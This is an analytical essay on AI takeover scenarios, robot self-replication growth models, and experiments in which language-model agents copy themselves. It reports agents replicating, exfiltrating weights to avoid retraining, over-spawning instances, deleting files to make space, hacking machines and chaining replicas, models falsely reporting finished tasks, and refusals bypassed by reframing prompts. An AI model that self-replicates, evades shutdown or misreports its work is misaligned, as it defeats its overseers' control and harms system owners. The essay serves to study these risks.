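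- **Shutting down the internet.** This could keep copies from spreading and coordinating. However, the internet has many redundant connections under different owners, and losing it would cripple services that people depend on.
- **Hunter programs.** Specialised AI tools could seek out and destroy the copies. Nobody knows whether they would work, and they might also escape control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, and that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis. But he deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and he assumes the AI system has spread around the world or soon will. His findings are therefore a reason to act early, and they don't show that early action would fail.

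Early action doesn't require a single off switch either. Joshua Keating noted in Vox that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once. The company running them can still stop them in every data centre it controls, but it may not act in time if the copies have deceived it.

People might also see a warning and disagree about what it means. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of AI misconduct that don't persuade the world to stop using AI. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win. But a revolution divides a population, while almost everyone would have a reason to resist a hostile AI takeover. That shared interest would help most once the danger was clear. Before then, companies that relied on millions of AI workers would have a strong reason to treat each incident as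 a minor fault.

### Copies on opposing sides

Several companies and states are likely to have advanced AI, and their systems might keep one another in check. Karnofsky accepts this as a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI. He thinks it fails if AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate to achieve them. In that case, he writes, what matters is the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans.

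This is true, but it follows from his starting assumption. Without that assumption, we can conclude little from the number of copies until we know which side they are on. If ten developers each run 30 million copies and one developer's system turns hostile, the attackers face 270 million copies as well as all of humanity. The other systems could search for the attackers' servers and repair the software the attackers were trying to break into.

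Coordination is most plausible among copies of one model because they share the same weights. A tendency that leads one copy to turn on its developer may well exist in all of them. Amodei expects copies to be able to work separately or together, as people do, although developers might train some groups further for particular tasks. Rival developers that use similar methods could also produce systems with similar motives, but similar motives don't guarantee cooperation. Two systems that each aim to control the same computers have a reason to fight, and either might gain more by reporting the other to humans than by staying silent.

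Rivalry between states could also lead a government that fears falling behind to skip safety tests and refuse to switch off its own systems while an enemy's keep running. It may also build AI sites with their own power supplies and strong defences. If the systems inside later turned hostile, they would already have the headquarters that Karnofsky thinks they would need.

### Keeping the power on

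AI systems also depend on people, however well their copies cooperate. Somebody has to run the power stations, repair the cooling and replace failed chips. This dependence is important in RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which its lead researcher summarised in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The three researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Like Karnofsky, they asked only whether an attempt could succeed, but their bar for success was much higher because every human had to die.

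The RAND researchers studied three routes to human extinction. They judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads were used. An engineered disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the researchers thought a combination of diseases could probably come close to killing everyone, if the AI system could also reach communities that had isolated themselves. The third route was to heat the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. The researchers judged that a few hundred million tonnes could make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that they considered this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing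 it.

The team concluded that an AI system would fail to cause extinction unless it had all four of the following:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover the plan;
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

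Maintenance matters because AI now depends on infrastructure that people keep running. In the pandemic scenario, the report's researchers, quoted in The Sociable, expected that this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. The AI system would then stop working before it could reach the survivors. To kill them too, it would need robots capable of maintaining its power supply and computers, and perhaps one another.

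*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND chose the wrong test, since conquerors rarely need to kill everyone they want to rule. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. The reply argues that once an AI system had control, it could cause extinction by any method and at any pace. It also objects that RAND required capable robots for the pandemic scenario when an AI system could hire people. This objection seems mistaken, at least for the early stages, because the passage that The Sociable quotes allows for either robots or human assistance.

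The point about control is stronger. An AI system that ruled through threats could keep its engineers alive and at work, so the need for maintenance would not prevent a takeover in Karnofsky's sense, or a disaster that killed millions but left the power grid running. But the Rotterdam example is a poor guide to what systems without bodies could do. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands, and the Dutch surrendered to a force that could plainly bomb another city. Copies on servers would need weapons or human followers to make a comparable threat. Until robots can do the maintenance, the copies would also depend on workers who could cut the power.

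## Models of how fast robots could build more robots

How fast robots could build more robots partly determines how long AI systems would need human maintenance workers. No group of robots has yet built more robots without people, so estimates of this speed come from models. Three of them, published between 1982 and 2026, use or arrive at a doubling time of about a year. Most robot production now grows more slowly than that.

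### The parts a factory can't make for itself

In 1980 a NASA study team designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. The team's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a 100-tonne "seed" that would unpack itself into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would pave the ground with slabs melted from lunar soil and put up a roof of solar cells. Mining robots would bring in more soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them.

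The team first chose a copying time of one year, then estimated that a factory would need 63 to 146 tonnes of equipment to make 100 tonnes of itself in that time. These estimates were consistent with a factory doubling every year, but they were far from showing that the design would work, and the team called them crude.

If each factory works only on its own copy, there are 131,072 factories after 18 years, making 13 million tonnes a year. The team's most striking claim, that output could by then match that of all human industry, needs faster growth. It assumes that all the factories work together on each new one, so that N factories finish the next in 1/N of a year. The time to reach N factories is then

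T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years

and the number of factories grows about 2.7 times a year, which means it doubles in a little over eight months. After 18 years the output is 3.7 billion tonnes a year, about 280 times as much as with separate copying. These are working years, however. The team's table counts two calendar years for each, probably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the long lunar night, so the 18 years are really 36.

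All of this growth requires a high degree of closure. Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into matter, energy and information. The factory must be able to shape every material it is made of, and to power and control the work. It must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

Closure is hard because every missing part calls for a machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own. Suppose the factory starts with P kinds of part, and each kind requires r further kinds on average. The full list then has

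P × (1 + r + r² + …) = P/(1 − r)

entries if r is below 1. With r at 0.9, the factory ends up needing ten times as many kinds of part as it started with. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Gilbreath argue that it must end somewhere, because the world economy already makes all of its own machines with a finite set of machines. But they say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set could be.

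The last few per cent of closure are the hardest to reach. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated that, for each kilogram of new factory, a simple design with 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kg of lunar soil to supply every element in full. A design with the 84 elements that American industry uses would need 2,984 kg. For 90% closure, 2 to 14 kg is enough in every design they examined. They suggested that it might be cheaper to ship the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. They cite earlier studies that found 90–96% closure attainable, but those studies were about space factories that make other products, so they don't show that a factory could make that much of itself.

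Chips are probably the hardest of these parts to make locally. A chip plant needs very pure materials, dust-free air, and machines that print patterns thousands of times finer than a hair. It can cost tens of billions of dollars, and the most advanced printing machines each weigh more than NASA's whole seed. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper on lunar factories, points out that full closure covers the tools as well as the parts, so a factory that makes its own chips must also make the chip-making machines. Finished chips weigh almost nothing, so they are easy to ship. Their low weight also makes closure by weight misleading, because a factory can supply 95% of its own mass and still be unable to produce one working robot.

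Factories that depend on imported parts can still grow exponentially if the supplier can grow as well. Suppose 5% of each new factory, or 5 tonnes, comes from Earth. After 18 years of doubling, the factories need about 655,000 tonnes of imports a year. If the supplier can send only 50 tonnes a year, growth becomes linear, because that is enough for only ten new factories a year however many already exist.

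### Three stages on Earth

Factories on Earth can buy what they can't make, so later models estimate how fast a large part of the economy could copy itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who describe it as rough. It divides the process into three stages, all beginning after AI can do most of the thinking in the economy.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system can watch what they do, give advice and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, from three gains:

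- Workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Firms become about three times as productive, because the top firms are about that far ahead of the average.
- The number of manual workers roughly doubles, as people whose office jobs AI has taken over move into physical work.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. Multiplying the gains probably counts some of them twice, since top firms may be ahead partly because they employ the best workers. Twice as many workers would also need more machines, materials and energy to produce twice as much. Even if the estimate is right, the gain happens only once, because people can only work so efficiently and AI can't direct more workers than there are.

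The second stage removes that limit because robots replace the workers. Forethought describes a set of factories whose different machines make parts for other machines and can together reproduce the whole set. It doesn't expect any single robot to build another. Many of the first robots might be humanoid because existing equipment is designed for people, but later ones could take whatever shape suits the work.

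Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, then the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. Those nine doublings would increase the number of robots roughly 500-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years at a constant growth rate. The pattern would have to stop at some point, since otherwise the number of robots would double without limit within six years. Forethought based its range of one to five doublings on how quickly costs fell in other industries, because it found no trustworthy figures for robots.

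The third stage is nanotechnology. Small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones, and Forethought uses living things to estimate the maximum speed. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. Both have brains, so reproducing that fast is compatible with some complex behaviour. However, rats grow from food that other organisms have already made and can reproduce without a chip factory, so the comparison is little help in predicting what engineers will achieve, even though it shows what is physically possible.

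### Where the one-year figure comes from

For the start of the robot stage, Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year. It has two ways of getting there.

The first compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value of what it makes. If a factory worth $1 billion could make $1 billion of new equipment a year, it would take a year to produce its equal. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives

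5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

The note gives these amounts in billions, but only trillions make sense for an industry of that size. Forethought's initial calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, roughly half the total, but Forethought thinks running factories day and night would more than make up for this. It also expects better management by AI to cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, which brings the estimate to a year or less. Much of that speed depends on an assumption about AI managers that nobody has been able to test.

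The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because a growing robot population would need new factories, and building them quickly costs more. It then shortens the estimate to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

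Calculations of how long a robot takes to pay for itself value its work at human wages, a weakness that the first method largely avoids. Those wages are high partly because workers are scarce, so an hour of robot work will be worth much less once there are hundreds of millions of robots. The income from a robot's work also can't buy another robot if nobody has the parts to sell.

Forethought's estimates aren't consistent either. In the main text, the first doubling takes on the order of a year, but the appendix that derives this estimate ends with "a few years". By comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

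Even if the number of robots doubled every year, robots would multiply slowly compared with software. Millions of copies of a trained model can start at once, whereas making the first million humanoids would take years. Software also improves faster. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology every one to four years. Physical work will probably be automated later than cognitive work, because there are fewer records of how people do it and real-world trials are slow and expensive.

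### Treating the economy as one replicator

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses much more detailed data. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, at a competitive cost, and can therefore operate robots. He then asks how fast the economy could grow with no new technology.

His method, input-output analysis, dates from the 1930s, when the economist Wassily Leontief drew up tables of what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into a tonne of aluminium. Binder uses the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, along with companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry holds. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-reproducing machine, worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow.

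An invented economy with a single product shows the idea. Let a be the share of output that goes on materials, energy and replacing worn-out machines, and let b be the amount of equipment needed to produce one unit of output a year. If the owners turn everything left over into new equipment, the growth rate is

g = (1 − a)/b

and the doubling time is ln 2/g. With a at 0.4 and b at 0.9, output doubles in just over a year. If people consume half of what is left over, it takes twice as long. The real calculation does this for all 402 industries at once, and looks for the mix in which every industry can grow at the same rate without running short of anything from the others.

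Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because building more factories is pointless without workers to staff them. In his model, an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

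Labour still has a cost in Binder's model, because the economy has to make the robots and computer chips that replace human workers. These are a small fraction of total output, so Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the growth rate. Most of the uncertainty lies in his assumption that the AI is good enough to run every machine. If robots could do nine-tenths of the work in a steelworks but kept breaking down on the last tenth, the tables would not show it.

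Binder answers that a few tasks only people can do would limit production less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes the freed workers can learn the remaining task, so it holds less well for one that takes years of training, such as repairing chip-making machines.

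Growth would be slower at first than the headline figure. The economy now makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two. If producers gave up fossil fuels, later doublings would take closer to two years than one at today's costs.

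Binder and Forethought both estimate roughly a year, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Forethought credits Binder with suggesting its factory method, and both calculations compare the output of existing industry with the equipment it uses. If that comparison is a poor guide to how fast an automated economy could expand, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### What robot makers produce now

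Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates how many robots of five kinds manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast output has grown since 2022 (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*). The last column shows how long a thirtyfold increase, or about five doublings, would take at each growth rate.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Time to grow thirtyfold |
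|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months | 4 years |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 40 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months | 17 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 13.5 years |

Denain and Rivière give an average doubling time of about three years, at which a thirtyfold increase would take about 15 years. It would take about five years at Binder's yearly doubling. But the three-year figure matches a simple average of five very different doubling times, and the slow growth of robotic arms raises that average. Only drones and vacuum cleaners have doubling times of roughly three years.

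Factories now make enough reducers for humanoid production to rise to about 30 times its 2025 level, if nobody else buys any. Most robot joints need a reducer, a set of precise gears that trades speed for force, because electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. Factories make about three million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, which limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year. The supply of a second type of reducer gives the same limit. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, which would cut the number to under 170,000.

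At their recent pace, humanoid makers would reach the 500,000 limit around the middle of 2028. Denain and Rivière doubt that the pace will last, because doubling output is easy when it starts at a few hundred machines, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity rather than work. The limit could also rise. Making reducers takes great precision but no clean rooms, and Chinese firms are investing heavily in them. Denain and Rivière expect reducer supply to at least quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

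NASA also listed precision parts among the things a lunar factory might have to import. Binder's tables are too coarse to reveal such a shortage, because an industry that makes gears can look large enough even if few of its factories can make the gears robots need. A shortage like this wouldn't limit growth permanently, but it would probably delay it by a few years while suppliers expanded.

The production figures don't refute the models, because the figures describe robots that can do only a few jobs. Robots have helped to make robots for decades without causing explosive growth. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open a Japanese plant where robots would build other robots under about 100 human supervisors. The number of robotic arms still takes eight years to double, most likely because demand for tasks like welding car bodies is limited. Demand for a robot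 that could do most manual work would not be limited in this way.

Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production to see what happens when demand suddenly jumps. American fighter production was growing by a quarter each year before the Second World War's mobilisation and nearly tripled each year during it. A similar acceleration would cut the doubling time for arms, drones and wheeled robots to 10 to 16 months, with humans still doing the work. This makes yearly doubling believable for one product. It supports Binder's claim about the whole economy less strongly, because governments got those aircraft by taking over car factories, and an economy can't double all of its industries by moving factories between them.

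Manufacturers also need time to build factories, from six to nine months for a fast Chinese project to two years or more for most Western ones, although converting a car plant can take under a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Their estimate mostly leaves out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only once many capable robots are in use. Human-run factories would therefore determine how fast production grows for the first few years, whichever model is right about later growth.

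### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the models leave out the slowest step, deployment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that a new capability affects society only after a long series of events. Firms have to turn a method into a product, customers have to learn to use it, and industries have to reorganise around it. Companies and governments can intervene at each step.

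Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the building and the work around it, which took decades. Early figures that Narayanan presented to a World Bank conference show a similar gap for AI. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

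Physical machines usually take longer, because mistakes can injure people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks saw a talk in 1987 about a self-driving car that had already driven on a motorway near Munich. He recalls that people began to think such cars practical only 20 years later, after a race organised by the American military. Even where AI works well, it may not replace the people it was expected to. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them.

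Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. Nobody knows whether AI able to do all cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so he thinks a few more years' delay matters little. He also expects such an AI to fit into a business like a newly hired skilled worker, without the reorganisation that electricity required. Regulation could slow adoption, but any country that allowed the robots would become so much richer that he doubts every country would refuse.

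His point about new hires is stronger. Self-driving cars took decades largely because the software couldn't handle unusual situations, and Binder's model assumes an AI that can. A factory that makes robots for its own expansion also doesn't depend on millions of customers changing their habits. But it would still need land, permits, power connections and insurance, all of which people control, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. Even a delay of a few years would matter for preventing harm, because it would give a government time to pass a law or a manufacturer time to fix a dangerous fault.

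### When capacity becomes harm

All of these models describe how many machines an economy could make. The machines cause large-scale harm only if somebody misuses them or people lose control of them. A million robots building houses may cause accidents, but their number alone isn't enough to predict how many people they will hurt.

People could misuse self-replicating robots even if the technology works as intended. Binder points out that military planners funded early input-output tables to learn how quickly industry could switch to making arms. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead can make four times as many weapons as its rival. The country would also need few workers to build the weapons and fewer soldiers to use them, so its government would depend less on the consent of its citizens.

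Loss of control is the other danger. Forethought expects faster industrial growth to bring it about sooner, since many routes to an AI takeover require control of new physical infrastructure. But a system that could take over existing machines might not need to wait for new ones. Manufacturers made 16 million drones in 2025, which is more than the number of humanoids that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for any year up to 2030.

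The NASA team also warned that a compact replicator loose on Earth could compete with people for space and energy, or bury them in its waste. One safeguard it considered was a "mule", a factory that can make other goods but lacks a piece of software or a process it needs to copy itself. The team expected a black market in kits to restore the missing piece. A software-only kit would be easy to copy and hard to suppress, unlike one that had to include a chip plant.

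## Experiments on language models that copy themselves

Unlike a new robot, a new copy of a language model needs only a computer that can run it. Researchers can therefore test self-replication directly in software, and their tests have become harder since 2025. Agents in the early tests already had the password to the machine they were meant to copy themselves onto, but by May 2026 agents had to break in first.

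### Copying onto a machine the agent may use

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai built agents from 32 language models and told each one to replicate itself. They used open-weight models because an agent can't copy the weights of a model it can use only through a company's servers.

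Each agent started in a container, a walled-off part of a computer that behaves like a separate machine. Its instructions included the login details for a second container but no directions for copying itself. The agent had to log in, transfer its weights and harness, and get both running. It also had to work out which supporting programs were missing, because the researchers had deliberately given it an incomplete list. The trial counted as a success if the replica replied to a researcher's greeting.

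Eleven of the 32 agents copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded seven times. A model with about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Models that did better on a general test of ability tended to copy themselves more often (a correlation of 0.69). None of them had special training for the task, so the ability to replicate seems to come with general skill at operating a computer.

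Ten trials per agent are too few to measure success rates precisely. An agent that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten trials about 11% of the time, so some of the 21 agents that never succeeded may be able to copy themselves. The true success rate for each of the two best agents could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

Pan and colleagues also made the second container harder to use and tested one of their strongest models on it. The agent deleted existing files when the disk was too full to hold the weights, and shut down other programs that were using the network connections it needed. Copying can therefore damage a machine even if the replica does nothing afterwards.

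### Testing the parts separately

To copy itself across the internet, an agent would have to get hold of its own weights, buy or steal access to computers, and keep that access. *RepliBench*, released in 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tests these skills separately. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining the weights, setting up copies on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the new machines. In one task, the agent opens a cloud-computing account and passes simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it tries to get a set of weights past security measures of varying strength.

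AISI tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest version of each. These scores are generous because a model passes a task if any one of ten attempts works. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

so a model could score above 50% on a task that it fails 93% of the time. Ten attempts may be realistic for installing software, but a bank probably won't look at ten forged identity cards from the same customer.

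Every model failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake ID. Several drew crude ID cards from simple shapes. AISI expected newer image generators to do much better. Some models also reported finishing tasks they had never started, or skipped steps that seemed unethical, so their scores may understate their abilities.

A model that can't do one of the necessary steps probably can't replicate in the real world. But a model that passes a separate test for each step may still fail when it has to do them all in sequence, so AISI doesn't treat a high score as proof that a model can replicate. As a rough illustration, a model that completed each of four stages 60% of the time would complete all four only 13% of the time.

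Success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The 60% is the success rate on tasks AISI describes as "simplified self-replication", not the chance that a model could escape. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the leading models of late 2025 were best at obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to set up copies and keep them running. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

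### Copying without an instruction

The tests so far measure whether a model can copy itself when someone tells it to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. They put 21 models in charge of an online service running on a cluster of computers, and gave each model ten trials in each of two situations.

In the first test, requests to the service piled up and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level, which it could do by starting more instances of itself. Zhang and colleagues recorded how often each agent started more than it needed. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the problem every time with an average of two new instances and never started too many. Qwen2.5-72B also solved it every time, but it started an average of 6.6 instances and exceeded the number needed in all ten trials.

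In the second situation, an automatic process kept shutting down instances to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. The two models' results were reversed this time. Claude Sonnet 4 started too many instances in nine trials out of ten, while Qwen2.5-72B never did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressure. But because a model's tendency can reverse between two similar tasks, we can't infer much from these results about what it would do in a third.

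"Uncontrolled replication" is a strong term for what happened. Starting more instances is the standard way to handle a busy service, and an engineer would use the same command. The agents' instructions were to take "appropriate measures" and didn't specify how many instances to start. For models such as Claude and GPT, no weights moved, because every new instance called the same model on the developer's servers. The results are better evidence of poor judgement about how many copies a job needs than of any drive to spread. Poor judgement could still be a problem, since copies use computing power and money whatever the reason for making them.

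Two further tests reused the first situation. When Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources, o4-mini, an OpenAI model, made copies in two trials out of ten, down from nine. When they also told it that failure would lead to its shutdown, it made copies in three. They treat this as a sign that a threat to a model's survival can override its instructions, but one extra trial out of ten could easily be chance. They also write that the Claude models obeyed the ban perfectly. Their table shows this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it also shows that Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every trial.

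Zhang and colleagues also claim that models behave less recklessly when they reason step by step first. In the first situation, reasoning reduced the share of trials in which two Qwen models started too many instances. In the second, the larger model started too many in 70% of trials with reasoning and 40% without. Yet they report a lower risk score for that model with reasoning (0.70) than without (0.85). Under their formula, a model that starts too many instances in 40% of trials can't score above 0.70, so the 40% figure, the 0.85 figure or both must be wrong.

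In a more dramatic case, Pan and colleagues told an agent, through a file, that a new version would replace it and that the old one would shut down permanently. They asked it to keep the system running and preserve its processes during the upgrade, and it copied itself to another machine. The instruction didn't mention copying, but copying is a fairly obvious way to keep a system running. They describe only one trial.

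Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues also gave a model a motive to copy itself, by training Claude 3 Opus on documents that said its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. When the model then had a chance to copy out its own weights, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. However, AISI reported at the end of 2025 that it had no evidence of models attempting to copy themselves spontaneously.

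### Breaking in first

Until 2026, researchers had tested hacking and self-replication separately. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research combined them in more than 1,000 runs, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Each run in the main experiment used two containers. The agent worked in one, and the other ran a website with a single security flaw that the researchers had planted. They prompted the agent to break into the second container and copy the model and its harness there, without telling it what the flaw was or how to exploit it.

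The agent had to find the flaw, use it to obtain a login, and take control of the machine. It then had to transfer the weights, about 119 gigabytes (GB) for the largest model, install the programs that run them, and check that the replica answered. Air and colleagues counted a run as successful if the replica answered. The open-weight models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in their runs a first agent broke in and then launched a second to copy the model.

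The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could not copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, where the agent can't reach them. Only the Qwen models in the table copied themselves.

| Model | Weights it had to copy | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
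|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
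| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Almost none of the improvement came from better hacking, since Opus 4, released in May 2025, had already taken full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. It usually failed afterwards, when it had to move a very large file and get an unfamiliar system working. Because the planted flaws were already easy enough for Opus 4, the experiment provides little evidence of how much better newer models are at breaking in.

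Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their main figures. This makes sense if the concern is someone trying to release a self-copying agent, who can reword the request until the model agrees. The Qwen models often refused to attack a machine without permission, but sometimes agreed when the prompt described the task as a hacking contest or a safety test. Anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away. The rates over all runs, including refusals, are more relevant to an agent that passes the same prompt to each of its replicas, since a replica that refuses makes no more copies.

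Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter about AI research, has described a separate experiment in which an agent found flaws about 80% of the time, exploited them 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time. Multiplying these gives about 37% for the whole attack. This is close to Palisade's 33% but only weakly supports it, because this agent had ready-made tools to help with the copying.

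### Chains of copies

To test whether replicas could copy themselves, Air and colleagues saved the machine that a successful agent had set up, started the replica on it, and gave it a new target with a different kind of flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%) at this second link. At the third, it succeeded in 6 of the 94 runs in which it didn't refuse (6%). It refused in another 327 runs, so its success rate over all runs at the third link was 1.4%.

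The replicas didn't get worse at hacking. At the third link, they took full control of the target in 96% of the runs they didn't refuse. As before, they mostly failed at the copying.

Air and colleagues then tested a chain of self-replication across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and did not intervene again. The model broke into the second machine, installed itself there, passed on the prompt and started the replica, which did the same to the third machine. The fourth machine had a working replica after 2 hours and 41 minutes, when the researchers ended the experiment.

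That is about 54 minutes per link, which fits the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues give for one replication. The chain shows that a model can do this without help, but one run isn't enough to estimate how often it would succeed. If each link had the 33% success rate that Qwen3.6-27B achieved in the main experiment, three links in a row would succeed about one time in 27.

### How many targets each copy needs

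Growth requires a reproduction number above 1. Suppose an attack on a suitable machine produces a working replica with probability q, and each copy can attack m suitable machines before someone shuts it down. Then

R = q × m

and the population grows only if m is greater than 1/q. At a 33% success rate, each copy needs more than three suitable targets. At the 6% of the third link, it needs about 17. If we count the refusals at that link as failures, it needs about 70.

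We can also use these numbers to estimate how quickly defenders would have to act. If every attack takes 54 minutes, a copy has to survive for about 2.7 hours to replace itself at a 33% success rate, or about 15 hours at a 6% success rate. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, so defenders working at their usual speed would be far too late in both cases.

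With unlimited targets and no defenders, Crawley and Tanaka's formula gives a doubling time of just under two hours at a 33% success rate and a little over ten hours at 6%. Even the lower rate would allow very fast growth. The supply of targets therefore matters a great deal, and when targets are plentiful, raising the success rate from 6% to 33% matters less than it seems to.

This calculation should not include Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, because Opus leaves behind a Qwen model and later growth depends on Qwen's success rate. Opus could keep attacking new machines itself, but it would still be one agent running on its developer's servers, and the developer could cut it off. An exponential outbreak of Opus agents would require someone to steal the weights first, and every target would need enough hardware to run them.

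### What Palisade's targets lacked

The value of q comes from tests on very easy targets. Each target had one easy flaw planted in it, and none had the firewalls or intrusion detection that companies normally use. The websites also stored a login that gave access to the whole machine, which real ones rarely do. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity who wasn't involved in the experiment, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He still thought the experiment was probably the first time an AI model had exploited flaws to copy itself onto a new server, although ordinary malware has copied itself for decades.

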